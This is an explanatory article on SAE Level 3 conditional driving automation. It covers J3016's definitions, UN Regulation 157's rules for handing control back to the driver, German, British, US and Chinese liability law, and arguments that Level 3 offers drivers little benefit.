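# Level 3 driving automation: what it asks of drivers and why experts disagree about its value

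## What Level 3 means and what it asks of the driver

In Level 3, or conditional driving automation, a car does all of the driving under certain conditions while a person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. That person may look away from the road while the system is driving, but must drive again when the car gives an alert or when something in the car plainly breaks. A typical Level 3 feature works only in slow, dense motorway traffic, so most journeys with one begin and end with manual driving.

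The term "Level 3" comes from a six-level scale, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The scale's current form appears in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers cite by its number, J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote this edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements. Manufacturers assign a level to each feature according to what they designed it to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify the assignment. Because the level applies to the feature, one car may have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, used at different times.

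SAE International issued the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. The April 2021 revision clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and allowed for a Level 3 user who takes over remotely from outside the car. Work on a joint ISO and SAE successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. "SAE J3016-2026" is on the agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The item gives only that designation and doesn't describe any changes to Level 3. A 2026 edition may therefore exist or be close, but its publication is unconfirmed, and in August 2026 the catalogue of the publisher DIN Media still listed the April 2021 edition as current. Researchers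 also use the 2021 edition, which Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call today's prevalent taxonomy in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, though they find it unclear to many of the people who rely on it.

### The terms

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International divides it into six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising what is there and preparing to respond
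- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals

The task does not include choosing a destination, route or departure time. The list is useful because a system can steer and control speed well but still miss some of what happens on the road. Level 2 systems have this limitation, so the driver has to handle the events they cannot recognise or respond to.

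An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer designed a feature. It can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed and density of traffic, and the state of the lane markings. One of J3016's examples is a feature that works only on motorways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, on well-marked roads with no construction. A Level 3 feature has to enforce these limits itself and must not switch on outside them. In practice, the limits can be inexact. If the lane lines fade for a short stretch, the system may keep driving by using a digital map or following the car in front, and only a longer gap in the markings counts as leaving the domain.

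An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. SAE International uses the term only for Levels 3, 4 and 5. The system can have a narrow operational design domain, so a feature that works only in traffic jams counts if it does all of the driving there. Automatic emergency braking does not count at any level, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

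The last term, "fallback-ready user", means someone in a car with an active Level 3 system who is qualified and able to drive it, and who is receptive to the car's alerts and to evident failures in the vehicle. This person has to be in the driver's seat. "Fallback" is what has to happen when the system can no longer keep driving. Usually the person resumes driving. If the car is no longer fit to drive, the person has to bring it to a stable stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition.

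With these terms, the difference between Level 3 and its neighbours fits in a few lines.

| | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver, while the system steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| Level 3 | The automated driving system | The automated driving system | The fallback-ready user |
| Level 4 | The automated driving system | The automated driving system | The automated driving system |

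In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used Super Cruise to explain the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Super Cruise, a General Motors system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong. The driver has to be ready to act with or without notice, for instance when another car cuts in or something falls off the truck ahead, and a camera aimed at the driver's face enforces that attention. Drivers can take their eyes off the road only from Level 3 up. Wendling said "There are no in-betweens!" and rejected the label "Level 2+", which suppliers use to sell some of the more capable Level 2 systems.

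A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop on its own whenever the need arises, so everyone on board is a passenger. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto the shoulder by themselves after a failure, but they may have no such option on a bridge without a shoulder. A system that depends on a person in even some of these cases stays at Level 3. SAE International adds that the numbers do not rank the levels by merit. Level 3 divides the work of driving between person and car differently from Level 2, but the definitions do not establish whether drivers are better off with it.

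### Receptive, without having to monitor

A Level 3 user does not have to monitor the road or the system, but does have to be receptive. SAE International defines receptivity as the ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. For example, someone who hears a phone ring and answers it was receptive to the ringing, but probably had not been watching the phone. By contrast, a driver using Level 1 adaptive cruise control has to keep checking the traffic and the gap to the car in front, and has to notice when the gap is shrinking without waiting for an alert.

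Drivers can monitor the road without watching it constantly. Even in an ordinary car, they look down to change the radio station or adjust the heating and are still monitoring, provided they check the road often enough to drive competently. A Level 2 driver has to notice problems, while a Level 3 user has to react once an alert or an obvious fault makes a problem plain.

This leaves two occasions when the user must take over. The usual one is when the car issues a request to intervene, an alert to resume driving. (UN rules call it a transition demand, and many studies call it a take-over request.) A Level 3 system issues this alert when the car is about to leave its operational design domain, or when the system detects a fault that stops it from driving reliably. The system keeps driving for a short time after the alert. In one example in J3016, a car's radar sensor fails, and the system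 alerts the user, slows down, and drives for several more seconds so that the person can take over in an orderly way. The standard specifies only that the time be sufficient and "at least several seconds", which leaves lawmakers to set their own limits.

The other occasion is an evident failure of the vehicle, which may come with no alert. For example, a tyre may burst and pull the car hard to one side, or part of the suspension may break. The automated driving system may have no sensor for such a fault, but a person in the seat can feel it, and J3016 makes that person responsible for responding. The duty covers only evident failures, so the user is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror, which is not obvious and does not affect the automated driving. A Level 3 system must hand back the driving at once when the user wants it, because the user may have felt something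 that the system has not detected. A Level 4 system may delay, for example until the car is through a tight bend.

Sudden hazards in traffic, by contrast, are the system's responsibility. J3016 counts responses to safety-critical and time-critical events as part of an automated driving system's normal operation, and Wendling told SAE International that handing control to a person in such a situation "doesn't make sense". In her view, the car has to deal with the emergency first and involve the person afterwards. That fits a car braking hard ahead or a driver cutting in. It fits the burst tyre less well, because that is also highly time-critical, yet in J3016's own examples the user steers the car to the shoulder. So a person who looks away no longer has to watch for other people's mistakes, but still has a small and probably rare duty to respond without warning to mechanical failure.

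### Why the user may read but not sleep

J3016 does not list permitted activities, but its rule that a Level 3 user need not supervise the system suggests that the user may read. Wendling's account supports this inference. She said the point of Levels 3 to 5 is to free the person in the driver's seat "to do other things". Someone absorbed in a book can still hear a chime or feel the car lurch, and then look up.

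Sleep removes that ability. A sleeping person may wake at an alarm, but SAE International requires the user to respond reliably and appropriately, and it describes a Level 3 user who has nodded off as having "improperly fallen asleep". Because the feature's design determines the roles, the feature is still Level 3 and the sleeper is still the fallback-ready user, but is failing in that role. At Level 4, by contrast, J3016 treats a sleeping occupant as ordinary. In its example, the occupant sleeps through the end of the motorway and the car brings itself to a safe stop.

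The definition leaves open many activities between reading a book and taking a nap. For example, it does not settle whether a person is receptive while wearing headphones or with a laptop wedged against the steering wheel. The user cannot move to the back seat or be too drunk to drive, because they must be in the driver's seat and able to operate the car. Within those limits, manufacturers define the proper use of each feature, and the law may narrow it further. Cars can also monitor the user. J3016 describes such monitoring as mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, where misuse matters most, but does not require it. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, due to take effect in July 2027, requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to Xinhua's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026).

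### One trip through a traffic jam

SAE International repeatedly uses the example of a motorway traffic jam, which shows how often a person's role can change in a single trip. Suppose a woman is driving home from work in a car with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. She drives to the motorway herself, with the same role as any other driver. She is responsible for making sure the car is fit for automated driving and for deciding whether to use the feature. The feature will not switch on until she reaches the traffic jam, because free-flowing traffic is outside its operational design domain.

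As traffic gets heavier and slows, the feature becomes available. She switches it on and becomes the fallback-ready user. The system steers, keeps its distance, stops and starts with the queue, and brakes when a van cuts in ahead. She takes out her phone and answers some messages. For a few hundred metres the lane markings are worn, and the system follows the car in front until they reappear. She does not notice the change and is not required to watch for it.

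Then the queue begins to break up. The system detects that it is about to reach the limit of its domain and issues a request to intervene while it continues driving. She has to hear or see the alert, put down the phone, look at the road, understand what the traffic around her is doing, and take hold of the controls. The handover is the transition from the alert to stable manual driving. When she resumes control, she becomes the driver again and the system disengages. Nothing is wrong with the car, so she drives on at normal speed and takes her exit.

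She might instead take over at the scene of a crash, to follow the directions of emergency crews sending traffic off the motorway. Or a serious mechanical fault might leave the car unfit to continue, and she would need to get it to the shoulder and stop.

She might not respond, perhaps because she has fallen asleep, is ill or has missed the alert. In J3016's diagram of this sequence, the user's failure to act leads to a "failure mitigation strategy": the car comes to a controlled stop in its lane and may turn on its hazard lights. UN rules use the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for what the car does to reduce danger when nobody takes over. J3016 allows a Level 3 car to stop this way but does not require it or specify how the stop should be designed. Stopping in the lane is also a poor outcome here, because the alert came as traffic was speeding up and the car would be standing still among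 accelerating vehicles. Some Level 3 cars may be able to reach the shoulder instead, but the definition does not require it.

Some experts argue that drivers gain little from being allowed to look away if they must stay awake, seated and ready to take over, and that the handover exposes them to a new danger. Others expect Level 3 to make motorway driving safer and more comfortable, and to free up time that drivers now spend watching the car in front.

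## How a handover works and what the law requires

J3016 does not specify exactly how long a Level 3 car must keep driving after a request to intervene, or how it should stop if nobody responds. UN Regulation 157 specifies both for motorway systems. It is published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on common technical rules for vehicles. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties that apply it, including Germany, Britain and Japan but not the United States or China.

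UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. Manufacturers must meet its requirements to get a car model approved, while national traffic law sets drivers' own duties. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the major revision that took effect in January 2023. Four supplements have followed, and the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to handover timing.

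### Where the system may drive and what it must handle alone

The system may activate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. The original regulation limited it to 60 km/h. The 2023 revision raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The revision also lets suitably equipped cars change lanes in normal driving, for instance to overtake.

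The system is off by default each time the driver starts the car, and the driver must deliberately turn it on. Before it switches on, the car must confirm that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. Its self-check must find no relevant fault, its data recorder must be working, and the road and weather must be suitable. If one of these conditions is no longer met during the drive, the car must normally signal the driver to take over.

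Once active, the system has to manage every situation, including emergencies. At 60 km/h it keeps a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, to the car in front, and it must avoid a collision even if that car brakes as hard as it can. UNECE also requires it to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision exceeds *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the speed difference in metres per second. This rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. With a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, which is hardly enough time for someone reading a message to look up, let alone steer.

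Where no specific formula applies, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and the system continues to drive afterwards. This agrees with Wendling's view that a Level 3 car must handle a sudden hazard before it involves the driver.

The regulation is also stricter about the burst tyre, which J3016 leaves to the user. UNECE lists a sudden loss of tyre pressure as an example of a "severe vehicle failure", and the system must manage failures while it is active. It may begin stopping the car at once, but it must also try to make a safe handover possible. UNECE accepts that the system may be unable to meet all of its requirements after such a failure, so an alert person in the seat could still help.

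### How the car checks that the driver is available

The car continuously checks whether the driver can respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a transition demand, also called a request to intervene.

Detecting sleep or incapacity takes longer. The car monitors signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. Unless at least two of these signs have each confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react, the car must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds.

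These limits allow a car to keep driving for some time after its driver falls asleep. If the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed and the driver falls asleep just after the last confirmation, the car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, 15 more to issue the transition demand, and at least another 10 to begin stopping. In those 55 seconds it covers about 900 m at 60 km/h and almost 2 km at 130 km/h. The system is still driving, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something happens that the system cannot handle.

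None of the availability criteria requires the driver to look at the road. UNECE has a separate test for attentiveness, which the car applies when the driver tries to take the wheel. The driver passes by looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning the head mainly towards the driving task. The two tests correspond closely to J3016's distinction between receptivity and monitoring. A driver absorbed in a film can be available, but must become attentive to complete the handover.

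### From the warning to manual driving

When the car must issue a transition demand depends on whether the reason is known in advance. For a planned event, such as reaching the exit where the driver's route leaves the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before that point if the driver ignored it. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must also do so immediately if it detects a fault that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

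The driver can also trigger a demand for a full handover by pressing the brake or accelerator firmly enough or by using the indicator.

The demand begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a physical cue such as a vibration. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within four seconds of the start, the warning must intensify and include a physical cue, such as a shaking seat or short jolts of the brakes, unless the car is stationary. It stays at this level until the handover ends or the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

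The car must stop films, games and other entertainment on its own screens as soon as it issues a transition demand or the system switches off, whichever happens first. This removes one distraction, and the blank screen also alerts the driver. However, the rule covers only the car's screens, so a driver watching a film on a phone has to stop it themselves.

Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it. The driver can take over by holding the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating. Holding the wheel alone is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. This UNECE requirement prevents a driver who is still looking at a phone from ending the automated drive just by grabbing the wheel.

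After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to a mode that continues to steer or control speed. Without this rule, a driver might believe that the Level 3 system was still active when the car was only assisting. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers such Level 2 assistance and keeps the driver responsible throughout. Safety functions such as emergency braking stay on, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver gets used to steering again.

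### If nobody takes over

The car must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand starts before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must stop where it reduces the risk most under the circumstances. If it can change lanes, that may be the hard shoulder, although it usually has to wait three seconds before starting to move across. A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane. The regulation therefore still permits the outcome described earlier, in which a car with a system limited to 60 km/h stands on a motorway as the jam around it clears. After any minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver must restart the car before using the system again.

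The ten-second rule limits how soon the car may stop waiting for the driver to take over, but it does not guarantee the driver ten seconds. After a severe failure the driver may get less time, and after an unplanned event the car may reach the problem before the ten seconds are over. Whether ten seconds is enough also depends on how quickly people can understand the traffic around them, which takeover experiments have measured.

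### How far the car travels in ten seconds

A car at a constant 60 km/h travels 16.7 m each second, so it covers about 167 m in ten seconds. The table adds 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system in Germany, and 130 km/h, the UN maximum. It also gives the stopping distance when braking at a steady 4 m/s², which is the square of the speed in metres per second divided by eight.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum forward detection range |
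|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | about 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

Each total is roughly how far before a planned event the demand has to come if the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes. At 130 km/h, that is more than half a kilometre before the exit. The car needs less distance if it slows down while waiting for the driver, and more if it brakes more gently.

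The last column gives the distances at which the regulation requires the forward sensors to recognise objects. (The figure for 95 km/h lies between the regulation's values for 90 and 100.) These distances are much shorter than the distance the car travels in ten seconds. A car whose sensors just meet the requirement would reach a stationary obstacle about 4.2 seconds after detecting it at 130 km/h, and about 2.8 seconds after detecting it at 60 km/h. The car could give ten seconds' notice of such an obstacle only if the information came from another source, such as a map or a traffic service.

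Because of this limit, the regulation requires the car to deal with the obstacle itself. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 130 m, which leaves some 20 m of the 150 m range for the system to react. The ten-second handover suits an exit, a change in the weather or a minor fault, while the car's own braking has to cover anything that appears suddenly. If the sensors miss the obstacle altogether, the car neither brakes nor issues a demand to take over.

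### The 2026 UN rules

Regulation 157 applies to one kind of system. In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving systems, in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is the version for the 1958 agreement, under which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that do not take part in that scheme, such as the United States and China.

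UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the new rules as the first global regulations for "fully autonomous" systems. They also matter for Level 3 because the accompanying guidance distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user from those that do not. A clarification that SAE proposed in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would make both kinds of feature aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving their operational design domain. A carmaker could not then use the presence of a fallback user to justify a worse stopping place.

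The user-related requirements mostly cover what the manufacturer has to provide. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, reviewed the draft in February. According to its summary, the system must clearly communicate its status and capabilities and, where applicable, give appropriate takeover requests and transition periods. Manufacturers must also design against misuse and inform and train users. When the feature depends on a fallback user, that user's role is to be available and respond. Further proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let such a feature hand control to the fallback user when police or other road-safety officials give instructions.

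The new rules set fewer fixed numbers than Regulation 157. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they rely on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, instead of a single performance threshold. That gives engineers more freedom but makes it harder for outsiders to know how long a driver will have to respond. A related proposal could make this matter for ordinary motorway features. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157, including its ten-second minimum, would not apply to a lane-keeping system already approved under the new regulation.

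American industry and officials both found the draft vague, but they objected to different parts. AAMVA wanted clear, testable criteria to separate Level 3 from Level 4. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the global regulation but objected that nobody can yet measure whether a system drives as well as "a competent and careful human driver". It argued that US law requires vehicle standards to be objective and measurable. It also thought no system could meet a flat requirement not to cause collisions.

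Neither version yet creates a general duty for drivers. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, voted for the global regulation on 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That vote placed it in the treaty's registry but did not make it national law. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and may decline by giving written reasons. (NHTSA is the US federal agency for road safety.)

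Regulation 185 is still a draft. Connected Automated Driving's online news report, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, gave about a month until the new regulation took effect, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets out a longer process. Under the notice, issued on 30 July 2026, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it is likely to take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. At least two rounds of amendments to both texts are already planned, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a request summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

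### What national laws require of the driver

Technical approval covers how a car must behave, but national law determines whether the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road and who is responsible after a crash. Compensation and punishment follow separate rules, so an insurer may have to pay an injured person even when nobody in the car has committed an offence.

Both kinds of case may depend on who was driving at the moment of impact. Regulation 157 therefore requires a recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, when and why it issued a transition demand, and when it began an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. The recorder's clock may be off by up to one second. At 130 km/h the car travels 36 m in that time, so the log may not settle a dispute about a crash during a handover. The regulation also does not require the recorder to log where the driver was looking.

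Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while a highly automated system is driving. The driver must stay alert enough to resume control without delay when the system requests it. The same applies when the driver realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. This second case resembles J3016's "evident failure" but may be broader. A burst tyre would clearly qualify, and heavy snow that the system has failed to detect might too.

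Under German law, the person who switches on the system remains the driver, even when not touching the controls. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to victims regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. The driver is also presumed liable unless they prove they were not at fault. They have a good defence if they were using the system properly and had no warning, but not if they ignored a transition demand. The act doubles the cap on the keeper's strict liability for death and injury, from €5 million to €10 million, when an automated function causes the crash. If the system was defective, the insurer may try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer.

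German law leaves the courts to interpret "without delay" and "obvious circumstances." "Without delay" does not mean instantly, but the act gives no number of seconds. The act also does not specify which circumstances are obvious to a driver who may lawfully be reading. A strict interpretation of "obvious circumstances" would reduce the freedom that section 1b grants drivers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving. Under the act, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if someone has to watch it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. The user therefore has no duty to monitor, but has to stay in a position to take control and respond to a transition demand. This duty is narrower than the German one, because British law relies on the car's demand and has no general test of what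 the user should have noticed.

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. A government-authorised company, usually the manufacturer, answers to regulators for that driving. The immunity continues during the transition period, the time the car allows for the handover, and ends when that period runs out, even if the user has not taken control. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The user remains responsible for other duties, such as having insurance.

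An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If the car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and may then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer does not have to compensate a person if the accident happened solely because that person negligently switched on the system at an inappropriate time.

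Much of the British system still depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The act requires the transition period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but leaves the details to be set when each feature is authorised. Courts may also have to decide how to divide the blame when a user takes over in time but crashes a second later because the situation was already dangerous when the car handed over control.

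In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, so a driver's legal duties can change at a state border. Florida treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under its traffic laws, even with a person on board. While the system is engaged, the state's ban on texting while driving doesn't apply. If the car still needs a human fallback, it must alert a licensed person when the system fails. That person must then take over, or the car must reach a minimal risk condition.

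In Florida, the system is the legal operator until it disengages, including during the seconds after an alert. This rule is part of the traffic code and does not determine who pays for a crash. Because the system cannot pay damages, an injured person would have to sue the driver, the owner or the manufacturer under ordinary negligence or product liability law. A jury might still find a driver negligent for ignoring an alert or for switching on the system in unsuitable conditions.

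California's Vehicle Code instead defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who engaged the technology. It requires an alert when the system fails and a way to stop if the operator cannot take over, but it has no equivalent of the British immunity and no rule for dividing liability between driver and manufacturer during a handover. The same car on the same kind of motorway can therefore have a different legal operator in different states.

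**China.** The national Road Traffic Safety Law, last amended in 2021, assumes a human driver and has no specific rules for Level 3. The mandatory standard due in July 2027 will regulate the cars but will not decide who pays after a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the national rule was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

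Some cities have made their own rules. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, require the driver of a Level 3 car to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time. The duty to monitor contradicts J3016, so a driver in Shenzhen could own a car that meets the technical definition of Level 3 and still have to pay as much attention as in a Level 2 car.

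Shenzhen also makes the driver liable for compensation when the car is at fault, both while the system drives and during the handover. The driver may then claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. In the national pilot programme that four ministries launched in November 2023, an approved company operates the cars and is liable for whatever insurance does not cover, though it may seek that money from whoever was at fault. Neither arrangement establishes who would be liable if a private owner elsewhere in China crashed during a handover.

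## The case that Level 3 offers drivers little

Some researchers and car executives think permission to look away from the road is worth little to someone who must stay ready to drive. The researchers mostly worry about the handover, while the executives mostly doubt that enough people will pay for the feature. Many of them would rather carmakers improve supervised Level 2 systems or go straight to Level 4.

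### A freedom that can end at any moment

Suppose a driver using Level 3 automation in a traffic jam expects to be stuck for forty minutes. She can't sleep, but she can answer messages or watch a film. She might hesitate to join a difficult meeting or unpack a laptop and papers, because the traffic may clear after five minutes and she would have to drive again. Eight separate five-minute periods are worth less to her than forty uninterrupted minutes, and she can't tell in advance which she will get.

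Specialists raised this problem before any carmaker sold a Level 3 system. *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews from April and May 2015 with twelve researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Nine worked on the same European project and all twelve became co-authors, so the interviews are informed opinion but not a survey of the field. The paper concludes that drivers may not welcome Level 2 or Level 3, because both would allow only a limited range of other activities. Natasha Merat of the University of Leeds said that the benefits would be minimal if the driver's main task was to observe the car. Bart van Arem of Delft University of Technology similarly wanted research to concentrate on systems that let the driver do something else and can bring the car to a safe state by themselves.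 Both remarks apply better to a Level 2 driver than to a Level 3 user.

Jan Andersson of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute asked who would want automation while remaining liable for a system they could only partly control. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge removes much of that worry, but the question still applies in Shenzhen.

This argument works only if drivers mainly want sleep or long stretches of concentration, or if the car interrupts them often. Carmakers expect more ordinary uses to be enough for drivers. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, an Associated Press report by St. John and Householder (2026), describes the eyes-off system that General Motors plans to launch in 2028. GM's Tyson Becker told them that drivers could use a phone or laptop, take a meeting or watch a film. GM is also planning for drivers who become absorbed in what they are doing. In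 its simulator, volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush, and researchers then have to pull them away from it. If drivers can do all that, the only thing they are certain to lose at Level 3 is sleep, which matters much more on a long night drive than in a ten-minute queue.

### The better the automation, the less prepared the person

The best-known argument about handovers comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which looked at industrial plants that run automatically until something abnormal happens and a human operator has to take over. Bainbridge argued that a designer who distrusts the operator automates as much as possible and leaves the person with the tasks that are too hard to automate. The operator then has to handle the most difficult situations with little practice.

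Manual skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but Bainbridge argued that after long enough spent monitoring, the same operator may make it swing around the target as an inexperienced one would. A driver whose skills have faded in this way might brake too hard or overcorrect the steering. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual is happening, so the driver needs more skill than normal.

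The operator also lacks a picture of what is going on. Plant operators keep a running set of predictions in their heads, and some came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build it up. An operator who has to act before doing this has minimal information. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) describes the same weakness in cars, where an alert may catch the driver's attention but leave too little time to work out what is happening.

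Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that alarms have to detect problems instead. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

These points apply unevenly to Level 3. The limits of human vigilance are mainly a problem for Level 2, whereas Level 3 relies on the kind of alarm that Bainbridge recommended. Skill should also fade more slowly in a car that drives itself only in traffic jams, since its owner drives the rest of the way. Because every jam ends, the owner also practises the routine handover on almost every trip, and Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. However, unplanned handovers become rarer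 as the technology improves. A driver might complete three hundred routine handovers before facing a first unplanned one, such as when a load has fallen from a lorry.

Drivers of Level 2 cars already show some of this complacency. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) describes drivers who come to assume that their system can handle any situation. Kyle Shanahan, a professional American football coach, had used Tesla's supervised system for years when he wrongly assumed that it was on, bent down for his phone and crashed into oncoming traffic. Mistaking which driving mode is active is called mode confusion. Drivers could make the same mistake in a Level 3 car that also has a Level 2 mode, although Regulation 157 reduces the risk by keeping Level 2 assistance off straight after a handover.

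Some drivers make the opposite mistake. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) describes people who feel fully responsible for safety, watch the automation too closely and sometimes have a higher mental workload than when driving manually. These drivers gain nothing from being allowed to look away. However, the paper treats Level 3 as requiring supervision, and a driver who understood J3016's definition would have less reason to watch.

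Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, is one of the most prominent critics of the handoff from car to driver. She argues that people with little to do become bored and turn to something else, so they are least prepared when control comes back to them. She also doubted that carmakers had tested their systems properly. Kyriakidis and colleagues report that in 2016 she pointed to aviation, where the US regulator would never let airliners land automatically without verifiable test evidence. Applied to Level 3, that standard would require a carmaker to prove both that the car can drive and that ordinary, distracted people can complete the handover.

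These problems threaten safety only where the car depends on the driver. If the car can stop safely when nobody responds, a driver who misses the alert causes a delay and perhaps nothing worse. Bainbridge herself proposed that systems shut down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive. Her counterexample was an aircraft in flight, which a person or a system has to keep stable. A car is much easier to stop, though it can't always stop in a safe place.

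An automatic stop helps when the driver does nothing, but not when a startled driver grabs the wheel and steers badly. It also cannot deal with a problem that the system has not detected. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing failure by compensating for it until it is too late. A car could do this by repeatedly correcting its steering for a slowly leaking tyre. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and a Level 3 user needs them to, because that user has to respond only to evident failures.

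### Google's tests with its own employees

Google formed its view of handovers by letting employees commute in its cars. The tests began in autumn 2012, according to *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. Volunteers from outside the team drove a Lexus to the motorway, merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched on the automation. They signed a promise to pay attention all the time, and they knew cameras were filming them.

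The volunteers all found their commute less stressful and tiring. One woman said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But the volunteers did not pay attention, although they had promised to. One turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that Waymo showed reporters videos that year of people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said it was hard for them to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness".

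The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but dropped the feature within days of the nap and decided to build cars that need no human intervention. Waymo made that decision partly because it also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. It now sells rides in driverless cars, so it has a financial interest in the debate over shared driving.

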